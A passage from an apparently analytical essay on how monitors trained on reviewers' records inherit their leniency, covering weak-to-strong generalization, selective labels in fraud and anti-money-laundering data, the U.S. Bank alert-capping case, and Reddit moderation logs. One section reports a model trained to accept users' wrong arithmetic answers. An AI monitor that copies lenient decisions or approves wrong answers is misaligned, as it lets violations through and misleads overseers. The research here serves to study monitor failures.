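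Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, casts doubt on how much the models were learning from the experts. Models of judges beat the judges in five sets of data, including Goldberg's. Formulas with random weights also beat the judges in four of the five, as long as each input counted in the right direction. When judges predicted students' grades at the University of Illinois, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models of the judges reached 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which inputs to consider but poor at combining them, so nearly any consistent way of adding up the right inputs will do better.

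This makes the old results less reassuring for a monitor. Dawes chose the direction of each input in advance, so the random formulas could never count a warning sign in someone's favour. Reviewers who have become lenient about suppliers get a direction wrong, and a model of their decisions will treat "long-standing supplier" as evidence that a transfer is acceptable, even though the rule makes no exception for suppliers. The studies also measured success by correlation over all cases, but a model can do better on average and still do worse on the one kind of violation its reviewers ignore, as in the transfer example.

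Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the same approach on judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. They trained one model to predict how defendants would behave and another to predict the judges' own decisions. From the second model, they concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal. If the noise comes from something outside the case file, such as a defendant's manner in court, a model of the judge cannot copy it. In this favourable case, imitation filters out mistakes. The finding does not show what happens to a mistaken rule based on the file itself. Bail records also have selective labels, since nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

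In a more recent example, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model on transcripts of human games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. They prove that this can happen when the model strongly favours its most probable moves. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 similarly takes whichever decision reviewers made more often, so it catches every violation among the transfers to new recipients and none among those to suppliers. A shared norm reduces the diversity of reviewers' decisions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, find in experiments with simulated experts that several forms of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

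### Strong models with weak supervisors

The psychologists' formulas had no knowledge of psychosis beyond the ratings. A large language model, by contrast, may know a good deal about encryption and customer data before it sees any approval record, and might use that knowledge to correct its teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with models as supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

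(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct answers. A value of 0 means that the larger model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. That task is the closest to an approval monitor's, because the model has to predict human judgements. Students also often agreed with their supervisors more than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they copied some of the mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then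 fell during the first pass through the training data.

Burns and colleagues then varied the type of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one experiment, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its answers, including the mistakes. The student hardly improved on it. When the errors were random instead, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. The researchers also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the formula for s(x) predicts.

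The clearest case of copying came when each question included the supervisor's answer. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Approval records often contain similar information, such as the reviewer's name or a field showing whether anyone has approved the same supplier before. A model can use these fields to predict the reviewer's decision without assessing the transfer.

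Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it needs explaining because a larger model has more capacity to copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by their assumptions. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalize complicated solutions more strongly, or its training may stop before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

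In all of these accounts the student does not fully fit its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound from earlier work that makes this explicit:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε).

In this bound, the disagreement is between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. A student that reproduces every label has no disagreement with its teacher, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Disagreement alone is not enough, because such results often assume that the student can represent the correct rule. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues expected a student with unlimited training data to imitate its teacher perfectly. If a company has years of approvals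 and selects the monitor that agrees most with its reviewers, it therefore removes the disagreement that lets a strong model correct them.

### Errors that strong models still copy

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers whose errors follow a pattern because they rely on misleading associations, such as recognising cows by the pasture behind them. The risk arises when one group of cases, such as cows away from pasture, is rare in the data. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always improves on its teacher if the rare group's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the cases the teacher labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. The paper's experiments on image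 and other classification tasks support these results.

An organisation could run into the same problem if its reviewers formed their habits when supplier transfers were rare and now label a queue full of them. But Liu and colleagues' theory favours the student by assuming that both models can represent the correct answer and that the teacher errs only because it has seen limited data. Reviewers who have adopted a laxer standard would keep making the same mistakes however many cases they saw.

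A strong model might still recover the right standard if it could be steered by its own knowledge of the rule. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train a model on easy examples only, or on no outside labels at all. None was reliable when some other feature of the data stood out more than the truth, or when one answer was much more common than the other. Approval records are likely to have both problems, since a familiar supplier is easy to recognise and violations are usually rare.

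*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct example of a model losing good behaviour after training on biased data. When a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters was trained on responses written from partisan viewpoints, the share of paired political questions it handled even-handedly fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because the AI model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training responses, but this probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

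Their other experiment more closely resembles lenient review. A model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and the training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers as well as for rejecting them. This made little difference, as the model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% afterwards. Harris and colleagues also trained versions with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they then described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, although three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement. The successful runs suggest that the model could already do the arithmetic and that ordinary training on lenient feedback failed to get it to use that ability.

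These models were small, and the trend that Burns and colleagues found suggests that larger ones may copy fewer labeling errors. But Burns and colleagues used models as supervisors, and they warn that human errors may be easier to imitate. Language models learn from human writing, so a strong one may already represent how people misjudge things.

Human mistakes can also lean consistently towards approval. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI system was usually but not always right, and let them research its answers online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. If reviewers behave like this, asking them to take more care over each approval could reduce the random errors in the record but leave just as many systematic ones.

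## Fraud and money laundering: cases nobody investigated

The company that trained a monitor on its file transfers had a reviewer's decision for all 1,400 of them. Banks and insurers investigate only a small share of their cases, so they have no decisions for the rest. Every transaction in the training data still needs a label, and those nobody investigated are usually labeled "legitimate".

### From alert to label

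Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, describe how banks look for money that comes from crime. Software checks transactions, traditionally against fixed rules such as a limit on the amount. When a transaction triggers an alert, a bank officer reviews it and either dismisses the alert or reports the transaction to a national authority (in the United States, in a suspicious activity report). A transaction that triggers no alert goes through without a human decision.

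Officers see only a small fraction of transactions. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) studies claims at Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, which settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate. The data contain about 2.5 million uninvestigated claims and 3,530 investigated ones.

Reviewers' leniency affects only the cases they see. If an officer dismisses an alert on a real money launderer, a monitor trained on that decision may inherit the officer's leniency. If the launderer never triggers an alert, the wrong label comes from a rule, a threshold or a staffing limit. A model learns from both wrong labels in the same way, but retraining the officers would correct only the first.

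### Why test results look better than they are

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Bail data leave that outcome blank. If a bank instead labels the cases it never investigated "legitimate", it mislabels any money laundering among them.

Suppose criminals use 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 accounts to launder money. The bank's rules raise alerts on 2,000 accounts, including 300 of the criminal ones. Investigators report 240 of those 300 and close the other 60 alerts, along with the 1,700 on honest accounts. In the bank's data, 760 criminal accounts now have the label "legitimate", 60 because an investigator closed the alert and 700 because nobody investigated them.

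The bank then tests two monitors on these labels. Monitor A flags exactly the 240 accounts that investigators reported. Monitor B flags 1,000 accounts, of which 600 are criminal, including 150 of those 240.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal accounts caught | 240 | 600 |
| Recall on the bank's labels | 100% | 62.5% |
| True recall | 24% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct, on the bank's labels | 100% | 15% |
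| True share of flags that are correct | 100% | 60% |

Monitor B catches two and a half times as many criminal accounts but looks worse on both measures, because the bank counts as false alarms the 450 criminal accounts that only Monitor B found. Selective labels therefore make a monitor that repeats the old decisions score better than one that improves on them. Overall accuracy is even less informative, since a monitor that flagged nothing would match 99.76% of these labels.

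The problem is well known, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes recent statistical methods for estimating a new system's performance despite it. Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour shows what the defendants the strict judge jailed might have done. A bank could learn something similar if some of its teams investigated more widely than others, but not about the kinds of transaction that every team ignores.

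*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes adding labels to the data where experts decide consistently, on the assumption that consistency indicates correctness. That may be reasonable when experts agree because the evidence is clear, but if investigators share a lenient habit, it would worsen the bias by adding labels that reflect their leniency.

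### Card fraud: customers report the misses

Cardholders have good reason to dispute unfamiliar payments on their statements, so card companies learn, after a delay, about many frauds that never triggered an alert.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system that uses both early and late information. Their data came from the payment company Worldline and covered 12 million transactions over 60 days, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators could check only 100 cards a day, by contacting the cardholders. The system combines two models:

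w × (delayed model's score) + (1 − w) × (feedback model's score),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The feedback model trains on recent alerts that investigators have checked. The delayed model trains on older transactions, whose labels the company can reasonably treat as known by then.

The feedback model can respond quickly to a new kind of fraud, but it is trained only on transactions that the system already flagged as risky. The delayed model learns from a wider range of transactions and can correct some of the system's misses. A fraud that raises no alert may be labeled genuine for a few weeks, but that label can be corrected later.

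Carcillo and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming that uninvestigated transactions are genuine. Each day they added 1,000 randomly chosen uninvestigated transactions to the training data, all labelled "genuine". This improved precision, the share of the top 100 alerts that were really fraud, by 5.84%. A random thousand contains only about two frauds, so nearly all of the added labels were right. The model could also learn from these transactions what ordinary payments look like, which it could not do from alerts alone.

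This is good evidence that the assumption can help on average, but it reveals little about a rare kind of fraud that the alerts always miss. If 50 of the day's 200,000 transactions belonged to a new scam, a random daily sample of 1,000 would include one about every four days, always labeled "genuine". The training data would contain no correctly labeled example of the scam until customers complained.

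When Carcillo and colleagues diverted five of the 100 daily checks to random transactions, the results were significantly worse than when investigators checked only the riskiest. Fraud is so rare that five random checks will usually find none. But Carcillo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which random sampling was better at detecting changes far from the cases a model would select for checking. A company that judges random checks by the fraud they catch that month will undervalue them.

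### Money laundering: suspicion as the label

Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out, and banks receive little feedback on the reports they file. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, adds that banks rarely learn of a conviction promptly, if at all. By the time they do, criminals may have changed their methods. Because developers have too few confirmed crimes to train on, they usually train models to predict which cases an institution will report.

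Two claims labelled "laundering" in Goldar and colleagues' insurance study show how much these reports can differ. In one, a customer claimed for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000. Someone had tampered with the engraved chassis number, and the number in the car's electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In the other, a customer claimed about $90,000 for goods supposedly taken in a burglary. A locksmith concluded that the customer had faked the damage to the door, and tax records suggested the household was too poor to have bought the goods. The investigator could have asked for bank statements to test this but decided it was unnecessary.

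Goldar and colleagues had 148 claims labeled as money laundering from 2020 to 2025. A claim received this label only if the insurer both refused to pay it and reported it to the authorities. A search of public court decisions found no prosecution for money laundering in these cases. The labels therefore lack outside confirmation, though the suspicions may still be right, since many crimes never reach court.

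The model trained on these labels was good at predicting them. It used 66 pieces of information available as soon as a customer filed a claim, such as the customer's insurance products and earlier claims. The researchers measured the share of laundering cases that the model ranked in the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, and took a weighted average. Random ranking would score 4%. A model trained on laundering cases alone scored 53%, and one that also trained on suspected fraud scored 65% and beat the insurer's existing rules. These results strongly support using the model to decide which claims to investigate first, but they cover only the laundering that the insurer reported, and nobody knows how much more there was among the 2.5 million uninvestigated claims.

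Staffing can also affect the labels. Goldar and colleagues note that the number of investigated claims varied over time, possibly because of changes in staffing, regulatory pressure or investigators' priorities. A model might learn to recognise periods with many investigations instead of suspicious claims. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations. This balances the dates, but the data still lacks the kinds of claim that investigators had no time to examine.

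### U.S. Bank: alerts to fit the staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, limited its investigations to what its staff could handle. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes this in unusual detail. The bank's parent company accepted the statement as accurate when it settled criminal charges in 2018.

From 2004 the bank used monitoring software called SearchSpace. One part of it scored each transaction every month by how unusual it was for that customer. Another applied written rules, which the bank called queries. The bank set a fixed number of alerts for the unusualness score, rather than investigating everything above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped alerts from the six queries that raised the most. The bank acknowledged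 in internal documents from as early as 2005 that staffing levels increasingly determined the limits. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

U.S. Bank had a way to find out what it was missing. From at least 2007, staff sampled alerts just below the cut-offs for several queries and asked investigators to review them. This is called below-threshold testing, and if investigators find little to report, the cut-off is probably low enough. At U.S. Bank, they often filed reports on well over 25% of the sampled alerts. In the year to November 2011, the rates for four queries averaged between 30% and 80%. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that receives these reports, gives the average for that year as 50%.

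The people who ran the tests wanted to lower the cut-offs, but the bank had too few investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers would eventually cross the cut-off anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim. The employee who prepared the minutes deliberately left out the main reason, which was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank was not dealing with.

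A new head of the anti-money-laundering programme arrived that July and ordered an end to the fixed limit on unusualness alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced the limit with score thresholds, which they set to keep the number of alerts at about 500 a month. Someone who saw only the thresholds could have mistaken them for a judgement about risk. Engineers who inherit a threshold can make the same mistake if they don't know how their predecessors chose it.

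The bank later reviewed transactions from six-month periods before it corrected these practices. The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports to the suppressed alerts. Most of the rest concerned money transfers that the bank had not monitored at all. The bank also replaced SearchSpace, but these figures come from the review, not from the new system's normal operation.

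The review led to about one report for every eleven alerts, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests. Those tests sampled alerts close to the cut-offs of a few queries, so their 50% rate doesn't necessarily hold for everything the bank left unexamined. They also show only what investigators would have reported, and a court might not have found all of it to be laundering. Even so, a consultant sampled 68 accounts that the limits had excluded in 2013 and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them.

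The bank's records also include a closed alert that would make a poor training example. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender who was one of the bank's top two customers in Kansas City. An analyst asked the local branch to explain them, and an employee replied that he was hesitant to contact the customer because the relationship was valuable. The analyst closed the alert as a 30-day deadline approached, before anyone had explained the withdrawals.

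A federal court convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering in 2017. Neither the conviction nor the closed alert shows whether these withdrawals were criminal. If staff often give valued customers the benefit of the doubt in this way, a model could learn to do the same.

SearchSpace used rules and a score for unusual behaviour. People set its limits, and it did not learn from investigators' decisions. The case therefore shows how tolerance can enter a record, but it is not evidence that a model learned that tolerance.

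### Pressure to over-report

The penalty in the U.S. Bank case was $528 million, which gives other banks a strong reason to report too much. An employee who closes an alert may have to defend that decision years later if the customer turns out to be a criminal. An unnecessary report requires some paperwork, and the authorities seldom tell the bank that it was unnecessary.

The result is known as defensive reporting. Goldar and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the UK's Law Commission, which found that institutions without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they are complying. Too many poor alerts can have the same effect. Jensen and Iosifidis note that more than 98% of money-laundering alerts can be false alarms, and Östman and colleagues warn that investigators who face so many may flag a transaction out of caution. The clinicians who overrode nearly every drug alert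 did the opposite, but accepting a false alarm would have meant changing a patient's treatment, whereas a bank officer only has to file a report.

One of the insurer's 148 laundering labels rests on a minor, unproven suspicion. A customer claimed for a damaged television worth about $2,000 and provided an order confirmation that looked manipulated. The shop confirmed the purchase was genuine, but a company linked to the customer had made it. He produced an invoice marked as paid but no proof that he had properly bought the television from the company. The insurer could not establish who owned the television and filed a report. Goldar and colleagues think the case, even if proven, would probably have ended in a small financial penalty. In the training data, this claim has the same label as the car with the false chassis number.

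Defensive reports make a monitor overestimate risk. Suppose investigators review 1,000 alerts of the same kind, of which 20 involve laundering. They report all 20 and another 180 to be safe. A monitor trained on those decisions will give such cases a score of 0.20, ten times the true risk of 0.02. If it flags all 1,000, a test on the investigators' labels will count 200 correct flags instead of 20. Over-reporting can therefore make a monitor look more accurate than it is, as missed cases do.

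Strict labels can also accumulate over time. A bank eventually finds out if it approved a fraudster but never finds out if it blocked an honest applicant, and banks commonly store blocked applications as confirmed fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, using more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They retrained the monitor over several rounds, each time setting the threshold so that it appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Among older applicants, the share of honest people it actually flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank would still have believed that the rate was 5%, because the data used to set the threshold contained the same false fraud labels.

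In that experiment the monitor became stricter because the bank discovered all of the misses and none of the false alarms. In money laundering the misses usually stay hidden too, so both kinds of error can remain in the data, and nothing in the data shows which is more common.

A bank can be too strict and too lenient at the same time. U.S. Bank projected that it would file 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007, although it was leaving many alerts unexamined. Those reports may all have been justified, but their growth doesn't show what the bank ignored. If a bank over-reports the alerts it examines and treats everything else as legitimate, a model trained on its data will probably flag familiar kinds of cases too readily and let unfamiliar ones through. Changing the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other, as with the lenient labels for supplier transfers.

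Experience may not correct either tendency. Goldar and colleagues cite research by Ogbeide and colleagues (2023) in which experienced anti-money-laundering professionals judged risk no better than novices, measured against court outcomes. Court outcomes are an imperfect standard because so few cases reach court, but people who rarely learn whether their judgements were right have little chance to improve.

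### What closed alerts do to a model

No published study appears to have measured how cases that investigators wrongly closed affect what a trained monitor misses. The closest is *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020), which used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The data contained 750 transactions that the bank had reported, 16,192 that triggered alerts staff dismissed, and 16,192 that triggered no alert. Staff dismissed 14,932 of the alerts after a brief look and the other 1,260 after a thorough investigation.

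Developers often leave dismissed alerts out of the training data. Jullum and colleagues found that leaving out either these alerts or transactions that nobody investigated can make the model worse. Their model treated both groups as legitimate and outperformed the bank's existing system. Dismissed alerts plausibly help because they show the model which transactions look suspicious but usually have an innocent explanation.

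But the model's task was to predict which transactions the bank would report. If staff had wrongly dismissed a class of transactions, a model that learned to dismiss them too would have scored better on this test. The results show that closed alerts contain useful information about investigators' decisions. To find out how many of their mistakes the model learned, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the closed alerts, perhaps starting with the 14,932 that received only a brief look.

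The insurance study used closed cases in the opposite way. Of its 3,530 investigated claims, investigators had closed 1,800 because they lacked enough evidence to go to the police. Goldar and colleagues labelled these claims suspicious, along with 1,582 stronger fraud cases, and the model got better at finding the laundering cases. They did not test the two groups separately, so the closed cases may have contributed little. Still, a case closed for lack of evidence differs from one closed because the investigator found an innocent explanation. An organisation that stores both as "closed" loses this distinction before training begins.

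Some developers train only on alerts, which avoids having to guess about transactions that nobody saw. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Zhang and Trubey with 6,113 alerts from a US institution, only 34 of which led to a report. A model like this can help to sort existing alerts. To use it on transactions that triggered no alert, one has to assume that

P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, s = 1).

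Here x is the model's data on a client, y = 1 means that the bank should report the client, and s = 1 means that the old system raised an alert. The equation holds if, among clients with the same x, those with an alert are no more suspicious than those without. It fails if the old rules used relevant information that x leaves out. The old system must also have had some chance of flagging every kind of client who might be laundering money. U.S. Bank broke this condition with a rule that stopped its queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the activity became. A limited review in 2013 estimated that, for just three queries, the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

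Simulated data avoid the problem of not knowing which real accounts launder money. Östman and colleagues built software that generates artificial bank transactions, so the researchers know which accounts are laundering. In one dataset, 1,850 of 100,000 accounts were. Removing some of the labels made detection worse, most of all for two of the three models that used the network of payments between accounts. The software can also mislabel accounts that take part in one particular laundering pattern, as an investigator might after coming to see that pattern as normal. The published experiments varied the number of missing labels but did not test this kind of error.

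## Content moderation: what was removed and what broke the rules

Social media platforms share the banks' problem, since nobody reviews most of what their users post. They also have a problem that banks mostly avoid, because whether a joke counts as harassment depends partly on who is judging. A moderator who leaves a rude comment up may have made a mistake or applied the rule well. Banks are usually trying to establish a matter of fact, such as whether an account laundered money, even if the answer is hard to find.

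### How moderators' decisions become labels

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post on Facebook or Instagram breaks a rule, such as the one against hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human. When a new model's predictions are low-confidence, reviewers can decide instead, and the model learns from their decisions. Meta concedes that under an older way of ordering the review queue, reviewers spent too much time on minor or clearly harmless posts, and many of their decisions did little to improve the technology.

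Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities, uses a language model to detect harassment. According to a Reddit support page quoted by Android Authority, the company trained the model on moderators' actions and on content that its staff and internal tools had removed. Some of the training labels therefore come from other software.

A removed post reflects a decision, but a post that is still online may be one that a moderator approved, one that a moderator overlooked, or one that nobody reviewed. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because approvals leave no visible trace, so researchers tend to treat everything still online as acceptable.

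Samory (2021) got around this in *On Positive Moderation Decisions* by using 49 subreddits that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. Comments that moderators had approved were closer in tone to removed comments than to unreviewed ones. They were angrier and more toxic than unreviewed comments and contained more swearing, probably because moderators mostly look at comments that have already caused trouble.

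Samory then trained simple classifiers on equal numbers of removed and never-reviewed comments. Their median accuracy was 74% at telling those two groups apart, but only 58% at telling removed comments from approved ones. They classified 46% of approved comments as acceptable, slightly worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on approved comments instead of unreviewed ones reached 66%. Here, using unreviewed comments as the "acceptable" examples made the model too strict, because its training data included no heated comments that a moderator had reviewed and allowed.

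Full logs are also difficult to use because they contain conflicting decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits over five years. About one in seven belonged to a dispute, in which different moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. When a bot acted first and a human last, the bot had usually removed the comment and the human restored it. When two humans disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average.

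Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct label because that decision lasted. This is a sensible convention, but whoever made the final decision may have been wrong about whether the comment broke a rule. They also found that almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. Moderators can remove a harmless comment along with its thread, and an engineer who labels every removal a "violation" will mislabel that comment.

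### Rule-breaking comments that stay online

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimates that moderators in 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits removed 4.86% of the comments that broke the rules between May 2016 and March 2017, and 10.54% in the last three weeks of December 2020. Violations made up about 6% of all comments in the earlier period and about 4% in the later one.

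A violation here means breaking one of eight norms that nearly all large subreddits enforce, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links. *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, an earlier study by Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, identified these norms from 2.8 million comments.

The earlier period alone had about 253 million comments, far too many to read, and a small random sample would have contained few violations. Park and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each subreddit on equal numbers of removed and remaining comments. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it. Paid annotators who had passed a test then judged samples of the flagged comments, three people to each comment, and confirmed roughly one in five as violations. Park also read a sample of unflagged comments and found that about 1% broke a norm. The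 estimated share of violations is

P(flagged) × P(violation | flagged) + P(not flagged) × P(violation | not flagged).

In one run for the subreddit r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of comments, which gives about 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 5.75%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times on randomly redrawn samples to see how much the result varied. For 2020, it ranged from about 2.5% to a little over 6%.

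The classifiers learned from past removals, so they would seldom flag a kind of violation that moderators everywhere ignore. Only the small sample of unflagged comments could reveal it. For 2020, that sample contained 400 comments, five of which broke a norm. The norms also came from studying what moderators removed, so anything moderators had stopped removing by 2016 would probably not count as a violation.

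Moderators probably never saw most of the 95% of violations that stayed up in 2016–17, so that figure doesn't measure their tolerance. Some subreddits also explicitly permit content that breaks one of the eight norms, such as vulgar comments. But moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar comments, and a model trained on their decisions can learn that difference.

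Chandrasekharan and other colleagues also built Crossmod, a tool that learns from a large set of moderators' past decisions across many subreddits and recommends removals. *Crossmod* (2019) reports a test on conversations from two subreddits with more than ten million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed comments the tool had scored and said they would have removed 95.3% of those it flagged, yet 98.3% of the flagged comments were still online. A subreddit with over 14 million members later adopted the tool, according to a University of Illinois talk announcement.

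A model trained on moderators' decisions can find many violations that the moderators missed, perhaps partly because of how developers choose the training examples. Suppose that 6,000 of a subreddit's 100,000 comments break the rules and moderators remove 300 of them. A model trained on all 100,000 comments would learn that rule-breaking comments usually stay up. If developers instead use the 300 removed comments and a random 300 of the rest, as Park and colleagues did on a larger scale, only about 17 of the random 300 will be violations. About 95% of the violations in the training data are therefore labelled "removed", so the model learns to flag them.

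This works only for violations that moderators remove fairly often. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 are misogynistic jokes, and moderators removed just one. The training data will contain that joke and about three that stayed up, so the model will give such jokes a score of about 0.25 and won't flag them at a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, a model trained on balanced data will flag a kind of comment only if moderators removed it more often than they removed comments overall, which here means more than 0.3% of the time. Balancing the data can make up for moderators' lack of time, but it doesn't help with violations they see and routinely ignore.

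Crossmod's result is what one would expect if most of the flagged comments had never been reviewed. Still, four moderators is a small group, and people may be stricter when a researcher asks them about a comment than when they are clearing a queue. The tool caught over 87.5% of the comments that the moderators said they would remove, so anything they would also have tolerated does not count as a miss.

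### Judging facts and judging violations

Park's annotators and Crossmod's moderators looked at comments and gave their opinion on whether each was a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that such judgments depend heavily on the question people are asked.

The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label every item in each of two conditions.

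In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person answered yes to any. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Since the rule depended only on those features, both methods should have produced the same labels.

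People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly (the normative condition) than when they only labelled whether the relevant features were present (the descriptive condition). The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people in the normative condition were also less likely to say that the feature was present. The two conditions differed most on ambiguous items. Their results were significantly different for 38% of all the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which the descriptive labellers had disagreed with each other.

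The people in the normative condition knew more about the setting, and "high skin exposure" may mean something different at an office than on a night out. To test whether this explained the difference, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group about the setting but not the rule. Their answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features, or whether they were asked about violating the rule or complying with it.

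The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against the normative judgements. In all four settings, models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding random errors to 20–40% of the training labels. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

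The choice of test explains part of this result. Models trained to answer one question tend to do worse when tested on another, and a test against the descriptive labels might well have favoured the descriptive models. The size and direction of the gap are more informative. A company that builds its labels from a checklist of prohibited features should expect a harsher monitor than a company that asks people whether the rule was broken.

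Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A wrong verdict can harm someone, not just misdescribe the world as a wrong factual answer does. In the earlier formula for a reviewer's cut-off, this means a larger penalty for false alarms.

A lenient label is not always an error. Suppose a checklist finds violations in 50 of 100 meals, but people who judge directly whether each meal breaks the rule find that only 35 of those 50 do. If reviewers make the same judgements as these people, an auditor who uses the checklist as the reference standard will measure their tolerance as 0.3, because they approved 15 of the 50 meals. Retraining the monitor on the checklist would remove this supposed leniency, along with the reviewers' judgement about close calls.

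The experiment doesn't prove that the lenient answers were right, and Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict. Their participants were online workers applying made-up rules, so they had no long history of approving things without incident. Leniency can evidently arise without normalization of deviance, but the experiment can't show how much more lenient people become with practice. Giving the benefit of the doubt also applies only when the case is unclear, so it may explain why someone approves a skirt of borderline length, but not why a reviewer approves an unencrypted file that plainly contains customer data.

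### When the rules change and the labels remain

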